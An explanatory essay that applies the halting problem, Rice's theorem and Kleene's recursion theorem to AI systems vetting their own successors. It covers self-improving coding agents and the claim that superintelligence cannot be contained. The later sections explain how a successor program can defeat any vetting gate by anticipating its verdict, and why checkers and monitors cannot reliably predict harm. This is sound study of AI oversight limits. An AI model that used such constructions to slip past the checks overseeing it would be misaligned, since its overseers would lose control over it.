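# Can a system predict its own future behaviour? Diagonal arguments, Rice's theorem and AI successors

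## What does it mean for a system to predict itself or its successor?

Self-prediction is a system's attempt to work out what it will do before it acts. A system may also try to predict the behaviour of its successor, a modified version that will replace it. Most of the tools for treating either problem exactly come from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. The subject dates from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such procedure can answer certain precise mathematical questions. In what follows, a predictor is any procedure that takes a description of a system and an input to it, and returns what the system will do.

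People ask this question about artificial intelligence because of an old idea that machines could design better machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, which could do the same in turn, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Some sceptics reply that a system unable to foresee what its modified self will do cannot improve itself reliably for long, since sooner or later it will adopt a change that makes it worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, defend a milder claim. They conjecture that self-improvement can continue without human help only in a system able to simulate its own operation, and they find no evidence that present language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fully have that ability. They draw on John von Neumann's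 theory of self-reproducing machines, in which a machine below a certain size can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build its equals or betters. They apply this threshold to language models by analogy.

### Programs are texts

A program is a list of instructions written in symbols, so it is also a text. Boaz Barak's textbook chapter *Code as data, data as code* illustrates this with a four-line program that computes whether two bits differ. The program has 107 characters, so at seven bits per character it becomes a string of 749 zeros and ones. Another program can take that string as input, just as it could take a photograph or a list of names. It can read the text, for instance to search for a forbidden command, change it and save the result as a new program, or run it.

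*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as an executable file, such as a model's saved weights together with the code that runs them. However large the file, it is a finite string of bits, so a whole number can represent it. Turing (1936) similarly gave each of his imaginary computing machines a number in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He wrote each machine's instructions in an alphabet of seven symbols, then replaced each symbol with a digit from 1 to 7.

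An interpreter is a program that executes other programs. The lecture slides of the University of Pennsylvania's *Code is Data* (2015) give about the simplest case there is: an interpreter receives the text "3 + 4" and returns 7. A universal interpreter can execute any program whatever. Turing designed one on paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes how it works. Its memory is a long tape with two regions. One region holds the instructions of the machine to be imitated. The other holds a running record of that machine's condition, which consists of the symbols on its own tape, the place it is reading and its internal state. The universal machine reads the latest entry in the record, finds the instruction that applies to it, writes the next entry, and begins again. If M_i is the machine with number i, and w is an input, the universal machine U satisfies

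U(i, w) = M_i(w).

The choice of programming language makes no difference here. The definitions of computation that logicians proposed in the 1930s look very different but turned out to be equivalent. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that these definitions capture everything that is computable in the ordinary sense. A limit that holds for Turing's machines therefore also holds for Python.

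### Halting and deciding

A universal interpreter is a predictor of a sort, because one way to learn what a program will do is to run it. But some programs run for ever on some inputs. A program halts on an input if it eventually stops.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives examples of machines that never halt, some much harder to detect than others. One machine, whenever it is in state 17 and reads a 1, writes a 1, stays where it is and remains in state 17, so it repeats that step forever. Another moves right along an empty tape, searching for a 1 that is not there. A decent compiler could catch both mistakes. A much harder case is a machine that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) and halts when it finds one. For more than three centuries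 no mathematician could tell whether that machine would halt, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does. Running it would not have settled the question, because however long it ran, it might still have halted later.

A total program is one that halts on every input. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some total program answers it correctly on every input. "Is this number prime?" is decidable, since a program can try all the smaller divisors and then stop. For the question "Does this program halt on this input?", a procedure can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops, but if the program never stops, the procedure runs forever without answering. No total program answers this question correctly on every input, a result known as the unsolvability of the halting problem.

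Decidability is only a useful notion for questions with many instances, because any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable. Consider whether the Fermat machine, which searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, ever halts. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them must be correct. In the technical sense, the question was therefore decidable even in 1700, when nobody knew which program was right. An undecidability theorem shows that no single method gives the right answer for every program in a class, which doesn't imply that nobody can tell what a particular program will do. Much of the disagreement about AI successors is over how far such a theorem limits what we can predict about a particular system.

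### Four kinds of prediction

The phrase "predict its own behaviour" covers at least four tasks, and readers can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

A system may have to predict its own next output. For example, a chess program might have to announce its move before playing it. If it always searches five moves ahead and then chooses the best line, it can complete the search, announce the result and play it. This task differs from other predictions because making the forecast is one of the system's own steps, so it takes time and can influence the output. A program can, in principle, have access to its own source code. Programs called quines print theirs by storing a template of themselves and filling the template with a copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a related program that simulates its own code for at most T steps. Without that limit, it would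 simulate itself simulating itself and never produce an output. The construction shows that a self-simulating program exists, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether any language model works this way.

The second task is to predict a successor's output on one given input. For example, if the successor is a new version of a list-sorting routine, the task might be to predict whether it returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. A software test can answer this with certainty by running the routine, provided it halts soon. But prediction can be hard even for a single input. Moser and colleagues use a score that gives a program 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. No total program computes this score correctly for every program, because the definition places no limit on how long the run may last.

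Another task is to predict whether the successor has some property over all inputs, such as whether a new routine sorts every list. Tests cannot cover the infinitely many possible lists, although a mathematical proof might. "Sorts every list" is a behavioural property, which means that it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. "Has fewer than 200 lines" is a property of the program's text, and another program can check it by counting. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies only to behavioural properties.

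The last task is predicting what the successor will come to know. Suppose the successor reads a rain gauge each morning and stores the figure. Its text shows that it will know the day's rainfall by nine o'clock tomorrow, but doesn't contain the figure. Mathematical discoveries raise a subtler form of this difficulty. If we could state today the counterexample that a search program will find next year, we would already have it and wouldn't need the search. The philosopher Karl Popper used considerations of this kind to argue that future knowledge can't be predicted.

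A system can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. If the successor prints 0 whatever its input, its predecessor can predict every output and every behavioural property. If the successor is a sorting routine with a proof of correctness, its predecessor can predict the result for every list, but once someone attaches a rain gauge, the same program will receive information that nobody could have worked out from its code. The theorems also apply to different tasks. Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs over unlimited runs, so it does not on its own prevent a system from predicting one output of one particular successor. Popper's argument has no bearing on whether a routine will sort correctly.

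### A, B and the gate

One example can illustrate these distinctions throughout. Suppose system A is in use and program B is a proposed successor, which A itself may have written. An automatic procedure called the gate takes A and B as input and either accepts or rejects B. The gate must always finish. If it accepts B, then B replaces A and may propose a successor of its own. Otherwise, A stays in use.

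Moser and colleagues define the gate as a total program V, where V(p, q) = 1 means that agent q may replace agent p. A score J measures how good an agent really is, and q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts every improvement. The difficulty is that the gate must always stop and answer, whereas J may depend on what an agent does over runs of any length and on any number of inputs, and there may be no program that computes it.

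Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It began with one coding agent, made of source code driven by a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it propose and carry out a change to its own code. The system added every new agent that compiled and could still edit code to the archive, and agents that scored better on benchmark tasks were more likely to be picked in later rounds. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

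The name alludes to an older design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The newer system's designers dropped that requirement because, in their words, such proof is "impossible in practice" for most changes. Even an apparently useful change, such as giving a coding agent an extra testing tool, has effects that depend on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that helps in one setup can confuse an agent in another. This obstacle differs from a theorem of undecidability, and it would remain even if every program halted.

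*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using a benchmark in the loop. ELITE writes several modified versions of the current agent, compares their code and merges the compatible changes into a single candidate. A gate then accepts or rejects the candidate by checking that it compiles, imports its components, keeps the required interfaces and stays within the permitted scope of modification, and by running short tests of the main program flow. If the candidate fails, the parent agent is kept. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison, a difference of less than one task, which is too small to rank the two methods. Without the validity checks on the modified versions, ELITE's performance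 collapsed.

So B can be better than A even though no gate predicted it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark runs are predictions of the second kind, repeated over a sample of tasks. They rely on the assumption that an agent which does well on the sample will also be better at modifying itself. ELITE's gate checks only that the candidate starts up and keeps to its interfaces. The language model that merges the changes judges that they will help, and Ren's team tested this judgement only by running the agent on the benchmark. Neither system tries to establish a property of B over all inputs, which a guarantee of improvement would usually require.

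## Why can no program predict the behaviour of every program?

A gate that guaranteed something about every output of B would need a predictor that works on any program A might propose. The simplest behaviour to predict is whether a program ever stops, but no predictor can do even this correctly for every program and every input. This is the halting theorem, which has a short proof.

### The diagonal program

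Suppose a programmer claims to have written a predictor called `halts`. It takes the text of a program p and an input w. It returns "yes" if p would eventually stop on w, and "no" if p would run forever. The proof needs no information about how `halts` works. Anyone who has it can write a second program, D:

```
D(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

D takes the text of a program p and uses the predictor to find out what p would do with its own text as input. Programs can run on their own text. A program that counts words, for example, can count the words in its own source code. D then does the opposite of what the predictor forecast for p.

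Now run D on the text of D. The call inside it becomes `halts(D, D)`, which must return one of two answers.

- If it returns "yes", the forecast is that D stops on its own text. D then enters the loop and never stops, so the forecast is false.
- If it returns "no", the forecast is that D runs forever on its own text. D then stops at once, so the forecast is false again.

`halts` is wrong about D whichever answer it returns, so it isn't a correct predictor for every program. The same construction works against any other candidate, because we can build a new D from each one.

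The argument is called "diagonal" because it can be pictured as a table, with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. The entries for the first three programs here are invented.

| | text of P1 | text of P2 | text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **stops** | runs forever | stops |
| P2 | stops | **stops** | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | stops | **runs forever** |
| D | runs forever | runs forever | stops |

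D's row contains the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every other row in at least one place. If D had a row and a column in the full table, the entry where they cross would have to be its own opposite. The mathematician Georg Cantor had used the same method to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of zeros and ones.

Textbooks usually credit the halting theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. But according to Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, the word "halt" does not occur there, and Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing digits. They find the familiar argument in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved the undecidability of a problem that is almost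 the same. In a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program", Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had explained a proof for halting to him in 1953. Strachey forgot the details but later found that the proof needed only a routine of a few lines. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer check a version of the proof for programs in Pure LISP, after supplying some of the definitions and intermediate steps themselves.

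### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the predictor always answers, that it is right about all programs, and that the program being predicted can run the predictor. If any of these assumptions fails, the contradiction no longer follows.

If `halts` never returns an answer, D waits forever and the predictor has made no false forecast. Predictors that sometimes give no answer can still be useful. Running p on w, for example, confirms every case in which p stops. Hamkins and Nenu add that a predictor can also recognise a program stuck in an exact loop, because a machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat the same steps forever. These methods can't settle runs that neither stop nor repeat, such as a search through ever larger numbers for something that doesn't exist. Such runs need unlimited memory, which *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko,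 Harré and colleagues, 2017) lists as one of three ingredients of undecidability, along with programs that can serve as data and the ability to negate a result. A computer with a fixed memory has finitely many configurations, so any endless run on it is a loop that a larger computer could in principle detect. This is rarely practical, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

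A predictor that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many pairs of program and input, not just a few contrived cases such as D. If it were wrong about only finitely many pairs, its author could add a table of corrections and obtain a predictor that is never wrong, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not establish how many of the mistakes involve programs like those people actually write.

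The third assumption holds whenever the predictor is an ordinary program, because its text is finite and a programmer can paste it into D. An observer outside D can predict exactly what D will do by waiting for `halts(D, D)` to return and reversing the answer. D defeats the particular predictor it contains, but other predictors may handle it easily.

Every program either stops on a given input or does not, so a complete and correct list of answers exists as a mathematical object, just as the list of all prime numbers does, but no program can produce it. Strachey therefore slightly overstated the result when he ended his letter by concluding that the function T, his name for the predictor, "cannot exist". Ord and Kieu make the same point in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* about the function that reverses those answers, which is well defined although no Turing machine computes it.

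### How a program obtains its own text

In the proof above, D must receive its own text as input. Strachey's routine takes no input and calls the predictor on itself. This seems impossible, because a text that contained a complete copy of itself and anything more would be longer than itself.

Quines, the self-printing programs mentioned earlier, get round the difficulty. The name, which Douglas Hofstadter coined, honours the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The note *Universality and quines* gives a three-line example in Python. Two lines are enough:

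```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

Line 1 stores a template, in which `%r` marks a gap, `\n` a line break and `%%` a single percent sign. Line 2 fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the text of both lines. The program can print its full text without containing a full copy of it because it uses the template twice, once as the text to complete and once as the filling.

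Kleene's recursion theorem extends the trick from printing to any task whatever. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states it as follows. For any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R such that, for every input w,

R(w) = A(⟨R⟩, w),

where ⟨R⟩ is the text of R. If either side runs forever, so does the other. In other words, whatever a programmer wants to do with a text and an input, some program does it with its own text.

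The proof builds R with the help of a program F, which fills in a template. Given any program text m, F writes out the text of this program:

```
on input w:
    run m on the text m, and call the result r
    run A on (r, w)
```

F only fills gaps in a template, so it always halts. Now give F its own text. It writes out the same program with F in place of m, and this is R:

```
R, on input w:
    run F on the text of F, and call the result r
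    run A on (r, w)
```

R first runs F on the text of F. This is the computation that produced R, so the result r is the text of R. R then passes this text to A, as the theorem requires. Fenner stresses that no program begins with its own description in memory. R computes its description early in its run.

Kleene proved the theorem in 1938, in the last two lines of a section of a short note. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, discusses eighteen results in logic in which the theorem plays an important part. He also reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found such a short, tricky proof, Kleene said he had just "fiddled around" with one of the assumptions.

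Strachey's routine is now legitimate, because a program can compute its own text, call the predictor on it, and do the opposite of what is predicted, without any special input. The routine does need the predictor, though. In one of Fenner's exercises, R instead runs itself in full and then does the opposite. R gets stuck in the endless self-simulation described earlier, so it never reaches the second step and no contradiction arises.

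The theorem also has a version for two programs, in which each obtains the text of both. The system A and its proposed successor B could therefore each contain instructions that depend on the other's whole text.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is only one kind of behaviour, and people who run a program usually care more about what it outputs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the difficulty extends to all of it. In modern terms the theorem concerns any property P of programs that meets two conditions:

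- P is behavioural. If two programs give the same output on every input, and run forever on the same inputs, then either both have P or neither does.
- P is non-trivial. At least one program has P and at least one lacks it.

By Rice's theorem, every such property P is undecidable, meaning that no program that halts on every input can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has P. Rice himself wrote about properties of the set of outputs that a program produces over all its inputs.

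Take the property "never outputs the word X", where X might be a slur or a password. It is behavioural, because it depends only on outputs, and it is non-trivial, because some programs output X and others do not. Suppose that a total program `never_X` could decide it. Then `never_X` would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program p stops on an input w, write a new program C:

```
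C(x):
    run p on w, and discard anything it outputs
    output "X"
```

If p stops on w, C outputs X, whatever its own input x was. If p runs forever on w, C gets stuck on its first line and never outputs anything. So C never outputs X if and only if p runs forever on w. By calling `never_X` on the text of C, we could therefore find out whether p stops on w, for any p and w. No program can do that, so `never_X` cannot exist. We only need to write the text of C, not run it. Logicians call this argument a reduction because it reduces the question about halting to the question about outputs.

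The general proof differs only in what C does on its second line. Suppose first that a program that runs forever on every input has the property P. We choose some program g that lacks P, and make the second line "do whatever g does on x". If p runs forever on w, C runs forever on every input, so it has P. If p stops on w, C behaves like g, so it lacks P. If the program that never stops lacks P, we instead choose a g that has it, and C has P exactly when p stops on w. In the case of the word X, g is the program that always outputs X.

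Deciding whether a program never outputs the word X is close to what Hamkins and Nenu call the printing problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Turing proved this problem undecidable in 1936. Hamkins and Nenu consider this the nearest his paper comes to the halting theorem, since a programmer can turn the halting problem into the printing problem by making a program print a special symbol just before it stops. Turing's proof went through a harder problem, but Hamkins and Nenu give a direct one. Suppose some procedure could decide the printing problem. We could then write a program q that takes a program p and uses the procedure to find out whether p, run on its own text, would ever print 0. If p would, q stops without printing 0, and if not, q prints 0. When q runs on its own text, it therefore prints 0 exactly when it doesn't, which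 is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

No program can decide whether another ever outputs X, but a search can confirm that a program does. The search runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the program outputs X on any input, the search will eventually find it. Rice proved a general version of this, for any output one might look for. The search cannot confirm that a program never outputs X, because a program that has not output X so far might still do so on the next input.

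Reductions also apply to physical systems. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil considers deterministic physical systems in which one could build a universal computer. A method for predicting the future of every such system would also predict whether the computer halts, so no such method exists, even though the laws of each system determine every step from the one before. Svozil notes that the argument does not cover systems too weak to support universal computation and self-reference.

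### Where Rice's theorem stops

Popular statements of Rice's theorem often omit the condition that the property must concern a program's behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Sakharov's entry in the online encyclopaedia *MathWorld* states the theorem exactly but then summarises it as the claim that only trivial properties of programs are decidable. Taken literally, that is false. "Is under 1 MB long" is a non-trivial property of a program's text, and a program can decide it by counting bytes. "Halts within 1,000 steps on the input 0" isn't behavioural either, because one program may waste 1,000 steps before giving the same output as another. It can be decided by running the program in question for 1,000 steps, which is the simplest case of time-limited prediction.

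But a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. One such property is that no shorter program behaves the same way. It isn't behavioural, since a short program may have it while a padded version with identical outputs lacks it. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove that no total program can decide it. If one could, a program R could compute its own text, measure its length, and search all program texts for a program q that has the property and is longer than R. The search would succeed because there are infinitely many different behaviours, each with a shortest program, and only finitely many programs are as short as R. R would then run q on its own input, so it would behave exactly as q does while being shorter, which contradicts q having the property. So no compiler can shrink every program to its minimum length, although length itself is easy to measure.

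As with halting, the theorem rules out only a single method for all programs. Rice followed his result with the remark, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, if the last line of a program deletes every X from the output, reading that line is enough to show that the program never outputs X. The theorem implies that each predictor fails on some program, not that some program defeats every predictor. If one predictor fails on its own diagonal program D, a second may get D right, but the second will have a diagonal program of its own. Combining a thousand predictors and taking the answer of whichever is most reliable for the case at hand doesn't help, because the combination is itself a single program with its own diagonal program.

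Rice showed that his result still holds for a predictor that only has to be right about programs that halt on every input, so the difficulty doesn't come entirely from programs that run forever. This bears on the idea of allowing only programs that always halt as successors.

### What a machine must lack

The diagonal argument doesn't depend on the details of Turing's machines, which raises the question of what kind of machine could escape it. Some critics of hypercomputation, the study of imaginary machines that could compute more than any Turing machine, had argued that such machines were self-contradictory, because a machine able to solve the halting problem could run a diagonal program and contradict itself. Ord and Kieu defend hypercomputation by replying that a contradiction arises only if a kind of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A more powerful machine can predict every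 Turing machine without contradiction, as long as it is not itself a Turing machine.

To make this exact, they define the diagonal function for any class of machines. Suppose that some inputs are codes for machines in the class. Choose any fixed output y₀, and any function k that always changes its input, so that k(y) ≠ y for every y. Then

j(x) = y₀, if x is not the code of a machine, or if machine x runs forever on x;

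j(x) = k(y), if machine x stops on x with output y.

Suppose some machine in the class, with code i, computed j. If machine i ran forever on input i, then j(i) would be y₀, so machine i would stop with output y₀. If machine i stopped on input i with output y, then j(i) would be k(y), which differs from y. Both cases are contradictory, so no machine in the class computes j.

Ord and Kieu then list seven abilities that together would let a class of machines compute its own j, and that no consistent class can therefore combine:

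1. Every machine in the class has a code that machines in the class can take as input.
2. They can tell whether an input is such a code.
3. They can tell whether a machine would run forever on its own code.
4. They can work out a machine's output on its own code, if it stops.
5. They can compute some function that changes every output into a different one.
6. They can branch, doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't.
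7. They can chain computations, feeding the result of one into the next.

Every kind of machine must lack at least one of these, and different kinds lack different ones.

| Kind of machine | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Turing machines, and so ordinary programs | Telling whether a machine would run forever on its own code |
| Primitive recursive functions, a class of programs that always halt | Working out the output of any program in the class on its own code |
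| All total programs | Either recognising which codes belong to the class or working out their outputs, depending on the coding |
| Accelerating Turing machines | Chaining computations |
| Neural networks with infinitely precise weights | A code for every machine that could serve as input |

An accelerating Turing machine is a hypothetical computer that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. To test whether an ordinary program halts, it simulates the program and marks a special square on its tape if the simulation stops. After one second, an operator looks at the square, and a blank means that the program runs forever. The machine therefore solves the halting problem for Turing machines, and it is universal, so it can simulate other accelerating machines. But it cannot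 act on a negative result, because the blank square is informative only once the second is over, when the machine has no steps left in which to do the opposite of what the result predicts. Ord and Kieu also consider an ordinary machine that can call on accelerating machines as often as it likes. This machine can act on their results, so although it still solves the halting problem for Turing machines, it cannot solve its own.

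The neural networks in the table escape for a different reason. Most of them have no code that another network could read, because there are more possible infinitely precise weights than finite inputs. A network on a real computer does have such a code, because its weights have finitely many digits.

Ord and Kieu argue only that these machines are logically consistent, not that one could be built. They also warn that a machine lacking one of the seven abilities might still compute j. A machine without ordinary branching, for instance, might have some unusual basic operation that does the same job. On ordinary computers, a program in a general-purpose language can read other programs in that language, check that they are valid, run them, alter their results, branch, and chain one computation to another. Programmers rely on all six of these abilities, so the missing one must be the ability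 to tell whether a program will run forever.

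## What do the theorems imply for an AI that vets its own successor?

The gate that accepts or rejects B is an ordinary program, so the limits on predicting halting and behaviour apply to it too. Sceptics about self-improving AI can build an argument on this:

1. A system can keep improving itself only if it reliably vets each proposed successor.
2. To vet a successor, it must predict how the successor will behave.
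3. No program can predict the behaviour of every program.
4. So the system will sooner or later accept a harmful change or reject the useful ones, and its improvement will stall.

The conclusion depends on a theorem about prediction, but it depends just as much on claims about what improvement and vetting require, which are not theorems.

### Who has argued this?

Parts of the argument are easier to find in the literature than the whole. Zhang and colleagues come close. They list "undecidability of improvement in general" among the properties they prove of self-improving programs, and they report that current systems stop improving after a few rounds. But they attribute the stalling instead to language models judging their own work poorly, and to a loss of variety from one generation to the next when models train on text written by other models. Much of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024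 studies of models that newer ones have since replaced. Zhang's team also argues that a suitably built self-improving program inherits the Gödel machine's guarantee of optimality, so they evidently do not think undecidability prevents progress.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a classification that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Some systems change their own code without necessarily getting better, as a self-rewriting computer virus does. Others improve within a fixed method and run into diminishing returns. A system capable of "strong" self-improvement would also get better at improving itself, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly done this. The diminishing returns come from the fixed method and have nothing to do with prediction.

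*A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) argues that machine intelligence has a ceiling. It places the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ₂. A typical Σ₂ question is whether there is any input on which a given program runs forever. Even someone with a perfect halting predictor could not always settle it, because they would have to try the inputs one at a time and would never finish if the answer were "no". Wiedermann concludes that "not even exponential growth of computational power" would help a machine to solve such problems or become superintelligent. A system could vet its successors perfectly and still meet this ceiling, so his argument doesn't support the claim that self-improvement fails for lack of vetting.

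### The successor that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues give the most exact version of the difficulty. Recall that their score J is 1 for a program that outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 for any other. Suppose that A outputs 0 on this input, so J(A) = 0, and let V be any gate that always finishes. They construct a successor that consults the gate about itself:

```
B, on input 0:
    obtain the text of B
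    run V on (A, B)
    if V accepts, output 0
    otherwise, output 1
```

B contains the texts of A and V and obtains its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem. If V accepts B, then B outputs 0 and is no better than A, so V is not sound. If V rejects B, then B outputs 1 and V has rejected a real improvement, so V is not complete. This proves their Theorem 1, which states that no gate that always finishes is both sound and complete for this score.

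B halts on input 0 because V always halts. But the gate cannot determine what B does by running it, because B would run the gate, which would run B again, and neither would finish.

The argument also works for any other behavioural score that ranks some behaviour above another. B adopts the lower-ranked behaviour if the gate accepts B and the higher-ranked one if the gate rejects B. If A's score lies between the two, an accepted B is worse than A, not just no better. Moser's team points out that the score could be the share of benchmark tasks a system solves, or its average reward in some environment. They contrast this problem with reward hacking, in which a system exploits a measure that only roughly matches what its designers want. Here the gate fails even if the score measures exactly what the designers want.

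### Searching for one improvement

A gate may not need to judge every candidate. It could skip any it can't assess and pick one that is clearly better than A from a long list of proposals. Moser and colleagues model this with two programs. A generator produces an endless list of proposed successors. A searcher reads the texts of A and the generator, and always finishes by either returning a program from the list or reporting that it found nothing. A sound searcher returns only improvements. A weakly complete searcher always returns something if the list contains an improvement. The searcher must choose from the list because it could otherwise return a one-line program that outputs 1, which beats A by definition.

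Their Theorem 2 states that no searcher is both sound and weakly complete for every generator. The proof builds a generator whose list starts with a program B and then repeats A forever. B works like this:

```
B, on input 0:
    run the searcher on (A, this generator)
    if it returned B, output 0
    otherwise, output 1
```

The recursion theorem lets the generator and B refer to the generator's own text. The searcher can do three things, and each is a mistake. If it returns B, then B outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it returns A, that is not an improvement on A either. If it reports that it found nothing, B outputs 1, so the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

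Skipping the difficult candidate doesn't help here because the list contains nothing else. A searcher would have no trouble with a generator that always listed an easily checked improvement first. But the theorem applies to a searcher that must handle every possible generator, including one written to defeat it.

### What this adds to Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". Once we fix A, "is better than A" is a non-trivial behavioural property of B, so Rice's theorem already implies that no program can decide it. They claim to add an explicit candidate that defeats each gate, a theorem about searching, and an account of how guarantees become possible again when the gate limits running time in advance. The candidate is the diagonal program from the halting proof with the gate in place of `halts`, so the technique is old,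 as they acknowledge. The theorem about searching goes further beyond Rice's theorem, which concerns deciding whether any given program has a property, not finding one example on a list.

The explicit candidate, B, illustrates a practical worry that whoever writes the proposals could exploit the gate by anticipating its verdict. Keeping the gate secret would prevent an outsider from writing B, but B would still be a possible program, so the gate's guarantee would still be false. Secrecy also weakens over time, because each acceptance or rejection is a clue to what the gate looks for. Letting the gate remember earlier cases doesn't help, because in any given memory state it behaves like a fixed gate, which some candidate defeats. Gates that flip coins provably face a similar limit. Dividing the work between an agent that proposes and another that reviews doesn't help either, because a single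 program can simulate both.

They make an exception for a gate that consults a human being, which they do not count as a computable procedure. Whether this exception holds in principle depends on whether a computer could compute whatever a human can. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) adopts the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can compute. If that is right, a person working with a computer is equivalent to some program, and Theorem 1 covers the pair as long as they always reach a verdict. To defeat them, though, B would have to contain an exact simulation of the person, which nobody knows how to write.

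### Gates that demand a proof

Either guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues consider a more useful sound gate, which accepts B only if B comes with a proof, in a fixed and trustworthy formal system, that B scores higher than A. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design of this kind. Checking a proof takes a finite number of steps, so the gate always finishes. Since the formal system proves only truths, the gate accepts only successors that score higher than A.

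Such a gate nevertheless misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could check every pair of old and new programs against every possible proof and list the pairs that the gate accepts. If the gate missed nothing, this would be a complete list of real improvements, and we could use it to find out whether any given program p outputs 1 on the input 0. We would run p while searching the list for the pair consisting of p and a program that always outputs 1. If p outputs 1, the run shows it. If p doesn't, the program that always outputs 1 is an improvement on p, so the pair turns up on the list. Either way we would get an answer in finite time, which is impossible because the question is undecidable. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, we could add them to the list and use the same method, so it must miss infinitely many.

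The difficulty in this proof comes from the old system, A. If we already know that A scores 0, every better B can come with a perfect certificate, which is a record of its run on the input 0, ending with the output 1. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, where the gate must give a final verdict on B without seeing any certificate. More demanding scores make the new system hard to verify again. If being better means sorting every list correctly, no record of finitely many runs can establish that B is better, and for any formal system we choose, some correct sorting programs can't be proved correct in it.

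### Can a checker tell whether a system is harmless?

The same mathematics appears in arguments about safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human. They ask whether a control procedure could let such a machine act when its actions would be harmless and stop it when they would not. The procedure would need a checker that decides whether running a program R on an input D will harm people. They show that no such checker exists by describing this program:

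```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HaltHarm runs program T on input I and then harms people. T runs in isolation and affects nothing outside the computer, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. A checker that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people.

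Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. In the best case, they write, we have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. In an earlier preprint with the same title, they compare this with ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. They add that it isn't obvious whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

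HaltHarm is easy to contain. A checker could prevent the harm by refusing any program that contains the instruction `HarmHumans`, although it would also refuse harmless cases in which T runs forever. A monitor could do better by letting T run and blocking the instruction if the program reached it, which requires no prediction. Both methods work because the proof treats harm as a single labelled instruction, but real actions have no such label. A bank transfer might pay a nurse or a hired killer, and a monitor would have to distinguish the two. This is a serious problem for containing a capable system, but it comes from ignorance about the world and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

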